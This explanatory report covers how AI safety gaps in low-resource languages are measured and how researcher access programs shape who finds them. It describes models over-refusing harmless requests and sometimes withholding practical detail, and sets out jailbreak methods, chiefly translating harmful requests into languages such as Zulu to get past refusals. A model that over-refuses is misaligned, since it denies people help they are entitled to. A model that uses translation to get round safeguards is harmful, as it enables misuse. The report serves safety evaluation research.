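# Researcher access programs and AI safety failures in low-resource languages

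## Background: refusals, low-resource languages and the claim to be tested

A researcher access program gives selected outside researchers free use of an AI company's models, early access to new ones, or permissions that ordinary customers lack. Applicants must meet eligibility criteria, which may concern their country, affiliation, record or research subject. These criteria influence who looks for faults in the company's models and which faults they look for. Some faults may show up only in languages with little digital text, such as Zulu, Hausa or Javanese. If the criteria exclude the people who could spot these faults, they may remain without the company knowing.

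### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, mostly from the internet. At that stage the model will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a crime. Refusal, where a model declines to answer a request, comes from later training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine model answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single score. Finally, GPT-3 answered more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to produce higher-scoring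 answers.

This training method is not specific to safety. OpenAI put helpfulness first during the training and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. But developers can use the same method to teach refusal, by having workers supply refusals as example answers to harmful requests and rank refusals above answers that comply. Human ratings are still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of the company's paid crowd workers.

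Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on a dataset that was over 96% English. Most of the requests in it came from people trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, so the mix of languages depended largely on who those people were. The finished model still sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which was an encouraging sign that such training can carry over to languages that are rare in its examples. However, a model that can follow instructions in a language will not necessarily refuse harmful ones in that language.

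Some developers add a second screen, a safeguard classifier, which is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic built two of them. Staff wrote rules in ordinary language that separate permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, from forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then generated requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on that material. One classifier checks the request. The other scores the answer while the model is still writing it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic tested the system on a set of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give an answer its training taught it to refuse. The system blocked over 95% of them with the classifiers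 and 14% without.

The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that uses less compute and refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of use. Both generations mainly target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A question about a poisonous household product would normally fall outside that range, so preventing a harmful answer would depend on the model's own training.

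Classifiers also draw mostly on English material, though less obviously. Sharma and colleagues varied their generated data in several ways, including translating some of it into other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier with downloadable parameters, goes further. Its developers wrote the full set of examples in English, then translated examples from every category into 46 languages, including Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali. *CREST* (2025) translated its training data into only 13 high-resource languages, meaning those with abundant digital text and datasets, and relied on similarities between languages to cover 100. Translation does not add dangers that the original writers never thought of, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, concludes that translated English tests miss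 harms rooted in a local culture.

Safety research also concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that researchers had studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, which also has abundant data. It then examined the technical reports for 20 leading multilingual models, and only five mentioned both safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Developers may do more than they publish. In its published tests of a recent frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), Anthropic tested harmful requests in only seven languages, none of them short of digital text, and gave one pooled score for all seven. The languages were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. But the company tested general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba,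 Igbo and Chichewa.

### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. In a labelled dataset, people have marked the right answer for each example, such as whether a sentence is abusive. The usual reference, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts 2,485 languages into six classes. It measures unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled datasets by the number of entries in two large catalogues of language data.

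| Class | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text or datasets | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled datasets | Bhojpuri, Fijian, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much text, too few labelled datasets | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
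| 4 | Very much text, fewer labelled datasets than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Abundant text and labelled datasets | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Joshi and colleagues group classes 0, 1 and 2 as the languages with limited or no data, which is a reasonable cutoff. By their figures, these classes have 2.3 billion speakers, but the average number of speakers per language differs greatly between classes. The billion speakers in class 0 are spread over more than two thousand languages, about 460,000 to a language. Class 2 languages, which include Amharic (22 million speakers) and Swahili (18 million), average nearly 16 million.

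The same authors compare two official languages of different countries, one with 29 million native speakers and the other with 18 million. The larger has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets in the catalogues, while the smaller has 5,500 articles and two datasets. These gaps are far larger than the difference in speakers. Having many speakers does help, but plenty of widely spoken languages still have few resources. According to *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), resources cluster around languages that have both many speakers and an institutional role, while small and endangered languages get almost nothing.

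Page counts also don't measure quality. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper that gives Swahili and Burmese as examples, says that besides being scarce, the available text is often poor and represents the language and its culture badly. The classes also date from 2020, so individual languages may have changed class since then. Safety researchers often set their own boundaries between high-, medium- and low-resource languages, so one paper can classify a language as low-resource when another would classify it as medium-resource.

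### Outside testers and how they reach a model

Outside testers check how a developer's models behave without working for the developer. Much of their work is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail. Testers send requests the model should refuse, vary the wording or language, and grade the answers. To test the classifiers described above, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a contest run through HackerOne, a company that organises paid searches for software faults. They had ten forbidden questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many different harmful requests. The organisers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the contest, and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Academic testers more often send a fixed list of requests in several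 languages and compare how often the model answers unsafely in each.

Work of that kind needs an API, the paid interface through which programs send requests to a company's model. A person can type a few dozen questions into a chat website, but a comparison across ten languages may take thousands, and the bill grows with the amount of text. Results can also differ between the two, because Anthropic's chat website adds standing safety instructions to every conversation, which a bare API request lacks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API and to 99.53% on the website. A tester who uses only the website would therefore miss most of the failures in the underlying model, which other businesses build into their products.

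A researcher access program can lower the cost of such testing by offering credits for API use, or widen its scope by offering access to a model before release or permission to work with weaker safeguards. In a related arrangement for professional users, Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, the version of its model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, to people and organisations it has vetted. Researchers whom a program turns away can still buy API access wherever the company sells it, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. But they have to cover the cost themselves, and they cannot buy access to an unreleased model.

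### Three different harms

Safety in low-resource languages covers at least three concerns, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

One risk is misuse. A person who wants dangerous help can use a translation program to put the request into a language such as Zulu, which they may not speak, and then translate the answer back. This worked against OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The victims could be anywhere, so the danger extends beyond people who speak the language.

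Ordinary speakers can also get unsafe answers to ordinary questions, without trying to get round a safeguard. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, presented toxic local products as safe for people when it answered in Hausa. Someone who believes such an answer may be poisoned. Testing a model with a list of forbidden weapons questions will not reveal this kind of failure, because the question is innocent and the danger depends on what people sell and use locally.

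The remaining harm is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request, such as a worried parent's question about how a poison works. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured this loss and some subtler ones. They copied four open-weight models and removed the refusal behaviour from each copy. Each original and its copy then answered the same requests, 300 in each language, all of which sound sensitive but are harmless. A judge model, an AI model that grades other models' answers, picked the more helpful answer in each pair. The study measures the helpfulness lost to safety training in each language by how often the judge model preferred the modified copy's answer. Because each model is compared with its own copy, general weakness in the language largely cancels out.

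Safety training mostly made models less helpful in other languages than in English, and outright refusals explained only part of the loss. Often both versions of a model answered, but the safety-trained one gave fewer practical details. In most cases, speakers of other languages also got weaker protection against harmful requests. One model, Qwen3, seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards rarely took effect there.

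The languages were Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. All of them have far more digital text than Zulu or Hausa, so applying the result to low-resource languages is an extrapolation. Yoon and colleagues did, however, find that the gap generally widened as resources shrank. Outright refusal may also be fading in the newest models. Anthropic recorded no over-refusals for Fable 5.1 through the API in the seven languages it tested, and 0.34% on the website. Those figures do not count answers that comply but omit information.

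### The claim in four premises

The claim that eligibility criteria leave safety failures unfound in low-resource languages depends on four premises.

1. **Models are less safe in some low-resource languages.** The premise concerns the language safety gap, the difference in a model's safety between two languages on requests of the same meaning. It says "some", so one language in which a model is perfectly safe would not refute it.

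2. **Finding the failures takes people who know the language and can query the model.** Knowledge and access are separate requirements. The alternative to a knowledgeable person is a tester with translation software and a judge model, and the premise is true only to the extent that this tester misses things.

3. **Eligibility criteria keep such people out or steer them to other subjects.** A rule about countries or affiliations can exclude a Hausa-speaking researcher altogether. A list of preferred subjects can admit the same researcher and direct the work towards something else.

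4. **Other criteria would therefore find more failures.** This is a prediction, and the other three premises do not guarantee it. It also requires that suitable people exist, that they would apply, and that they would find failures which nobody else was about to find.

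## How to tell whether a model is less safe in one language than another

The first premise is that models are less safe in some low-resource languages. Researchers can test this by comparing how often a model gives unsafe answers to the same harmful requests in English and in another language. But a difference can also come from a bad translation, a model that did not understand the request, or a grader who misread the answer. All three are more likely in a language with little digital text, so researchers need ways to distinguish them from a real safety gap.

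### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, but researchers also use the measure for harmful requests with no trick in the wording.

A model's attack success rate depends partly on how safe the model is in general and partly on how hard the requests are to refuse. Some test requests are barely harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found that answering many of them would not break the AI companies' rules under any reasonable reading. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Answering it raises a model's attack success rate, although the answer is not unsafe.

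Those two factors are present in both languages as long as the same model answers the same requests. But translation errors, incomprehension and grading errors vary with the language, so they can create an apparent gap where none exists or hide a real one.

The number of attempts per request also affects the measured failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works, while others allow only one attempt. If a model gives an unsafe answer with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 10% of the time in every language. A tester sends each request once in English and once in each of four other languages, and counts the group of four as a failure if any of its answers is unsafe. The tester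 would measure 10% for English and 34% for the group, even though the model is equally safe in all five languages.

### Grading errors

Researchers usually have a judge model or a simple program grade the answers, and the choice of grader can determine the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small open-weight models. They translated the answers back into English and graded them in three ways, counting a request as a success if the best-scoring answer among the four languages passed.

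| Grader | What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | The answer contains no stock refusal phrase | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | The answer gets a high risk score | 62.7% |
| Judge model | The answer is specific, convincing and not a refusal | 2.7% |

Of the eight jailbreak methods in the study, translation ranked first under the keyword check and last under the judge model. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. The keyword check counted these answers as successes because they contain no refusal, but they give a criminal no new information. The researchers did not check their judge model against human judgments, so its 2.7% figure may also be wrong, but the keyword figure is clearly far too high.

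Better graders can have the same weakness if their definition of success is too broad. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, translates answers back into English and passes them to a judge model, but counts an attack as successful whenever the judge does not classify the answer as a refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) warns against this reading because a model that refuses less often has not necessarily given harmful help.

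A grader can also be more accurate in one language than in another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

measured rate = (share of unsafe answers the grader catches × true rate) + (share of safe answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems both give unsafe answers half the time, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured unsafe rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the grader catches 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% of the second system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones. The same arithmetic applies to one model in two languages.

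False alarms matter most when a model is very safe. Suppose the true rate of unsafe answers is 2% in both languages and the grader catches 90% of them in both. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 5% in Hausa, the measured rates will be 2.8% and 6.7%. A reader would conclude that the model is more than twice as unsafe in Hausa. The usual protection is to have people who read the language check a sample of answers. In the Singapore-led tests reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the human judgment counted wherever it differed from the judge model's.

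### Conditioning on English

A tester can remove much of the effect of a model's general safety and the difficulty of the requests by looking only at requests that the model handled safely in English. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 harmful requests safely in English. In another language it fails on 30 of the 100, including 4 that it also failed on in English. It therefore fails on 26 of the 95 requests that it handled safely in English.

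| | Safe in the other language | Unsafe in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 69 | 26 | 95 |
| Unsafe in English | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The attack success rate in the other language is 30%. Of the 95 requests that were safe in English, 26 fail in the other language, so the conditional rate is about 27%.

The two figures are close here because the model is very safe in English. They can differ widely for a less safe model. For example, a model might fail on 40 of 100 requests in English and 45 in the other language, with 38 failures in common. Its attack success rate in the other language would be 45%, worse than the first model's, but its conditional rate would be about 12%, because it fails on 7 of the 60 requests it handled safely in English. Most of its failures are not specific to that language, so its developer should start by improving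 safety in general.

The conditional rate can be above zero even when a model is equally safe in both languages. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. A model that fails at random one time in ten in every language would have a conditional rate of 10%. The rate also ignores requests that fail only in English, so it can't show that a model is safer in the other language. Calculating the rate in the opposite direction as well addresses both problems. In the table, only 1 of the 70 requests that were safe in the other language failed in English, or 1.4%. Chance alone would not produce 26 requests that failed only in the other language and 1 that failed only in English.

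Dahir (2026) published counts of this kind for Somali in *SomaliBench Eval*. He paired 100 harmful requests in English with Somali translations that he checked as a native speaker, and sent both versions to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma-2-9B refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali. It therefore refused 40 requests only in English and none only in Somali.

Most of Gemma's 40% conditional rate comes from unclear answers. Dahir used a judge model to sort the answers into refused, complied and unclear, and he checked a sample of its labels. Of the 40 answers counted as failures, only 10 complied with the request. The other 30 were unclear, meaning they were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language. If only harmful help counts as a failure, the conditional rate drops to 10%.

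### Incomprehension and over-refusal

The other three models gave mostly unclear answers in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B also refused everything in English, but in Somali it refused 7 requests, complied with 12 and gave unclear answers to 81. Aya-23-8B refused 83 requests in English and 5 in Somali, but the number it complied with also fell, from 17 to 4, so it looks much less safe in Somali when measured by refusals and safer when measured by compliance.

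Dahir then sent the models 50 harmless requests in Somali to see how well they could use the language. He judged 32% of Gemma's answers helpful, 2% each of Llama's and Aya's, and none of Qwen-2.5-7B's. These models can barely hold a conversation in Somali, so their unclear answers to harmful requests are weak evidence about their safety training. Such answers make a model look unsafe if the grader counts every non-refusal as a failure, but safe if it counts only harmful help.

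The second mistake is easy to miss because its result is reassuring. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) looked for it by giving ten models that can fetch web pages 296 harmful requests in seven languages, including Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request came with the address of a page containing harmful material, and they graded the answers models gave after fetching the page. In the four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 64.3% of answers were harmful in English, compared with 52.7% in those four languages.

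The researchers tested whether the small models understood the requests by asking them to summarise each one in English. The models identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four lower-resource languages. A judge model also sorted the non-harmful answers by type. By its estimate, refusals stayed near 25% of all answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The small models had become less useful to all users, including those with harmful aims. In a related test, where the models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of the non-harmful answers were real refusals.

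Nawal and colleagues found the opposite in four commercial models, which understood the requests much better. The share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages, and most of the non-harmful answers were real refusals. Models fetched more pages when the request was not in English, so the researchers also looked only at requests for which a model had fetched the page when asked in English. For those requests, the harmful share rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other six languages. This measure resembles the conditional rate, but it selects requests the model accepted in English rather than ones it answered safely. The researchers had no native speakers to check the grading in the four lower-resource languages, but the increase is large.

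The contrast suggests that a small model's apparent safety in Igbo may disappear as its Igbo improves. If a developer adds more Igbo text to the training data without more safety training, the attack success rate could rise. Part of the danger would be new, because the model could now give usable harmful answers, but the lack of safety training would have existed before the change.

Over-refusal can also look like safety. A model that refuses every request in Zulu has an attack success rate of zero in Zulu but is useless in that language. To detect this, testers add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) created these by replacing the dangerous words in harmful requests with innocent ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of their translated harmful requests, but refused 32% of the harmless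 requests in one set and 45% in another. Qwen3.5-27B was about as safe but refused 3.5% and 17% of the harmless requests in the same two sets.

The harmless requests need checking too. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels on Neuwinger and colleagues' harmless requests. They often disagreed because a softened request still sounded dangerous, so the true over-refusal rates are probably lower than the measured ones. Over-refusal is clearer in Aya-23-8B, which refused 34% of Dahir's harmless requests in Somali and 5% of his harmful ones, so its refusals had little to do with harm.

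### A model that separates the causes

Conditioning on English deals with two of the confounding factors, and harmless requests and comprehension tests help with others. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate several causes at once in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They adapted item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, AI models replace pupils, harmful requests replace questions, and a safe answer counts as a right one.

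Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when ability and difficulty are equal, and more when ability is greater. The table defines the other symbols and gives invented values for one model and one request, first in English and then in another language.

| Symbol | Meaning | English | Other language |
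|---|---|---|---|
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | 1 | 1 |
| θ | The model's general safety | 1 | 1 |
| δ | The model's own advantage or weakness in the language | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | The hardness of the request in English | −1 | −1 |
| γ | The extra difficulty of the language for all models and requests | 0 | 0.3 |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language | 0 | 0.9 |

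In English, ability minus difficulty is 1 − (−1) = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. In the other language, ability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and difficulty is −1 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.2. The difference is 0.6, and σ(0.6) is 0.65. The chance of an unsafe answer is therefore 12% in English and 35% in the other language.

Most of that increase comes from τ. If τ were zero, the probability of a safe answer would be σ(1.5), or 0.82. A developer who saw only the drop from 0.88 to 0.65 might add safety training for the whole language, when the main problem is this particular request. It may have been mistranslated, or it may concern something the model handles badly in that language.

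The formula also shows why percentage gaps can mislead. The three language terms together lower the sum by 1.4. For a much safer model that starts at 5 instead of 2, the same reduction lowers the probability of a safe answer from 99.3% to 97.3%. The language problem is equally large on the underlying scale, but the percentage gap is 2 points instead of 23.

The data alone cannot show how much of a failure is due to γ and how much to τ, because raising one and lowering the other can give the same prediction. So Zhang and colleagues added assumptions. They set the language terms to zero in English, and used the 40 requests that seemed to behave most similarly across languages as fixed points, where τ should be close to zero. For the other requests, the method keeps τ near zero unless the data strongly suggest otherwise.

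The researchers applied this to MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), with 0 for invalid answers, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe.

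#### What Zhang and colleagues found

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models more often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. Many of the configurations are variants of the same model, so the 22 results are not fully independent. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, 6 of the 16 models still did worst in English.

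Zhang and colleagues checked whether incomprehension explained this, as it did for the small models that Nawal and colleagues tested. They used a second judge model to review Grok's answers in English and the three lowest-resource languages, and it found incomprehension in only 2.2% of them overall and about 4% in Javanese, the highest share. Removing those answers changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained at least six points worse than Javanese, Swahili or Bengali. They did not check the other companies' models this way.

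Answers in low-resource languages were also less consistent. The ten answers to one request were more often a mix of safe and unsafe in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. Researchers who ask each question only once will get noisier results in the languages where they most need reliable ones. They will also overstate the conditional rate, because some of the apparent gap will be due to chance.

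Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered a great deal for a few extreme cases. Native speakers who rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations found noticeable problems in 11% of them. In Bengali, a request about starting a car without its key became a request about warming a car, and models gave safe answers to that version only 43% of the time. Poor translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. A researcher who checks only the average effect of translation quality might ignore it and report a mistranslated request as one of the worst safety failures in the language.

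Some well-translated requests also had an extreme τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 of them and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Several depended on American institutions such as the FBI or the social security number. Others seemed less threatening or less specific in the target language, even though the words were translated correctly. Zhang and colleagues treat such mismatches as only a possible cause, which is sensible because the speakers reviewed so few requests.

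Request-specific problems were most common in the two languages that are hardest to cover. τ was larger than the language's overall effect for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The formula can partly predict results in a language even without data from it. When the researchers left out all the data for one language, the formula ranked a random safe answer above a random unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But τ contributed nothing to that result, because estimating it for a language requires testing requests in that language. General knowledge of a model and a set of requests can therefore give a rough forecast for Hausa or Zulu, but it cannot identify which requests will fail unexpectedly in those languages.

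#### How far the results reach

Only three of the ten languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, are low-resource by the researchers' classification, whereas one study covered in the next section tested 79 languages. The main results also rest on a single dataset, MultiJail, whose faults include 45 requests out of 315 that a judge model rated harmless or mostly harmless. A second dataset, XSafety, gave a similar result, with 22 of 53 configurations doing worst in English. The models were mostly small, cheap versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not hold for today's frontier models.

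Grading is another weak point. Two of the researchers checked 300 answers and agreed with GPT-5.2's grades on 93% and 97% of them, but native speakers helped only with Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For Swahili and Javanese, the checkers relied on Google Translate. In a comparison of three judge models, their grades differed most often in Javanese, on 16% of answers, compared with 9.5% in English.

The individual values of τ also depend on the reference language. When the researchers repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages in place of English, the lists of the 100 requests with the highest τ overlapped only partly. The finding about English was more consistent, with between 19 and 22 configurations doing worst in English whichever language was the reference. This is good evidence against assuming that every model becomes less safe outside English, but it does not refute the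 first premise, which concerns only some languages.

### Translation and local rewriting

If an English request names an American agency, a Korean translation still names that agency. Local rewriting also replaces people, places, organisations or products with ones from the country where people speak the language. Translation shows whether a safeguard still works when the language changes, while local rewriting can also show whether the model recognises dangers that its developer never wrote about in English.

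Comparing an English original with a locally rewritten Korean version would mix the effect of changing the language with the effect of changing the subject. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *ROK-FORTRESS* by writing four versions of each of 670 requests: an American subject in English, the same subject in Korean, a Korean subject in English, and the Korean subject in Korean. Native Korean speakers translated and rewrote the requests, then translated the results back into English to check the meaning. The project, by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, also used 565 requests with no local references, in English and Korean.

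The researchers scored 14 models for harm from 0 to 100, giving more weight to more dangerous details. Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean subject lowered it by about 4. Korean is not a low-resource language, so these results are weak evidence about Zulu or Hausa. The same design would work for those languages if someone could write the local versions.

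The models seemed safer in Korean partly because of how the requests were worded. Many requests contained jailbreaks that experts had refined against mainly American models, and some of these seem to have worked less well once translated. When Lee and colleagues sent short, direct requests without the jailbreaks, the average difference between the languages shrank to about 1 percentage point. The five closed models from American companies still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, but the five general-purpose open-weight models complied more often, by 6 points. If the researchers had used only the elaborate requests, they would have missed that the open-weight models were less safe in Korean.

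Neuwinger and colleagues compared translated and local versions of dangerous requests in up to 60 languages. Their software removed the dangerous words from an English request, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with either general terms or local names. Local names made the attack less successful against most of the leading models they tested. But when the rest of the wording stayed the same, the two kinds of request succeeded about equally often, though often on different subjects. Fewer than half of the subjects that produced a failure did so with both general and local terms.

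A test that uses only translations would therefore miss some failures even if its overall attack success rate were accurate. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also pairs a literal translation of each request with a localised version, in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Neuwinger and colleagues' software suggests that some of this rewriting can be automated. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rated its requests 4.46 out of 5 on average for cultural fit, but they covered only 11 languages, with one or two raters for each.

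## What tests have found in low-resource languages

The best-known evidence for a language safety gap is a 2023 test of GPT-4. Researchers have since tested more models in more languages, and the results differ so much between models that no single figure describes the gap.

### GPT-4 and ChatGPT

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate. They sent every version to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and translated the answers back into English. They counted an attack as successful if the answer engaged with the request, and put refusals and unclear answers into separate categories.

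GPT-4 engaged with 5 of the 520 requests in English, just under 1%, and with 79% in the four low-resource languages combined. The combined figure counts a request as a success if GPT-4 engaged with it in any of the four languages, so each request had four attempts, compared with one in English. The rates for single languages are lower.

| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
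| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The gap is still large without the extra attempts. Single-language success rates average 35% for the four low-resource languages, 8% for four languages with a moderate amount of data and 3% for four high-resource ones. If success in one low-resource language had been unrelated to success in another, the combined rate would have been 84%, which is close to the actual figure, so the requests that succeeded were not simply the same ones in each language. A tester who tried only Zulu would have found about two thirds of the requests that succeeded in at least one of the four.

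GPT-4 refused fewer requests in Hmong than in any other language, but two thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear. In the low-resource languages, it often only identified the language or translated the request into English. It also misread some requests, for example by mistaking a computer script for the script of a play. Like the garbled Somali answers described earlier, these responses are weak evidence about safety training. The Zulu and Scots Gaelic results are better evidence, because GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to around half of the requests in those languages.

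A model can also engage with a request without giving expert help. Yong and colleagues compared these answers with those from a popular English jailbreak, which worked on 56% of the requests, and found that the jailbreak produced more detailed and technical answers.

Simply translating a harmful request seems to work less well as a jailbreak on later commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that single translated requests were ineffective against ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in four southern and eastern African languages, including Zulu. Longer conversations still produced harmful answers.

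Yong and colleagues studied misuse, while Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who built the MultiJail set of requests, also considered people who simply write in their own language. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), they found that models including ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages, such as Javanese, as in high-resource ones, even when the user was not trying to get round the safeguards. But the MultiJail requests are themselves harmful, so this result does not show that innocent questions in low-resource languages are also more likely to get dangerous answers.

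There is far less evidence on innocent questions. The clearest case is Inuwa-Dutse's Hausa study of GPT-OSS-20B and toxic local products. The same model almost never gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests that Neuwinger and colleagues translated, so a model can score very well on a standard safety test and still endanger a Hausa speaker who asks about a household product.

### A test in 79 languages

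In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The study measured how often models failed on requests they had answered safely in English, a conditional rate like the one described earlier. Mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, so a model that passes an English safety test may fail on a large share of the same requests when they are translated. Chance accounts for part of these rates, as it does for any conditional rate.

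The failures cluster in certain language families, mostly the same ones for every model. Migone warns that this pattern is confounded with degenerate translation, so the languages that look worst may partly be those in which the translation software produces garbled requests. This weakens what would normally be evidence that safety training carries over badly to those families.

Differences between the models are better evidence. The ordering of the families varied from model to model, and this variation remained under every control Migone applied. If every model receives the same badly translated request, the translation alone can't explain why only some models answer it unsafely.

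These rates do not show which model is safest, though. Migone conditioned on English in three ways that all estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, even though their answers stayed the same. A developer could pick the method that ranked its own model highest.

Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). The company sells multilingual training data, so it has an interest in the result. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) gives an earlier account of what appears to be the same study. It reports more than 210,000 answers, or about 265 requests per model in each language. The requests came from existing English test sets. Commercial software translated them, people reviewed samples of the translations, and an automated grader scored the answers.

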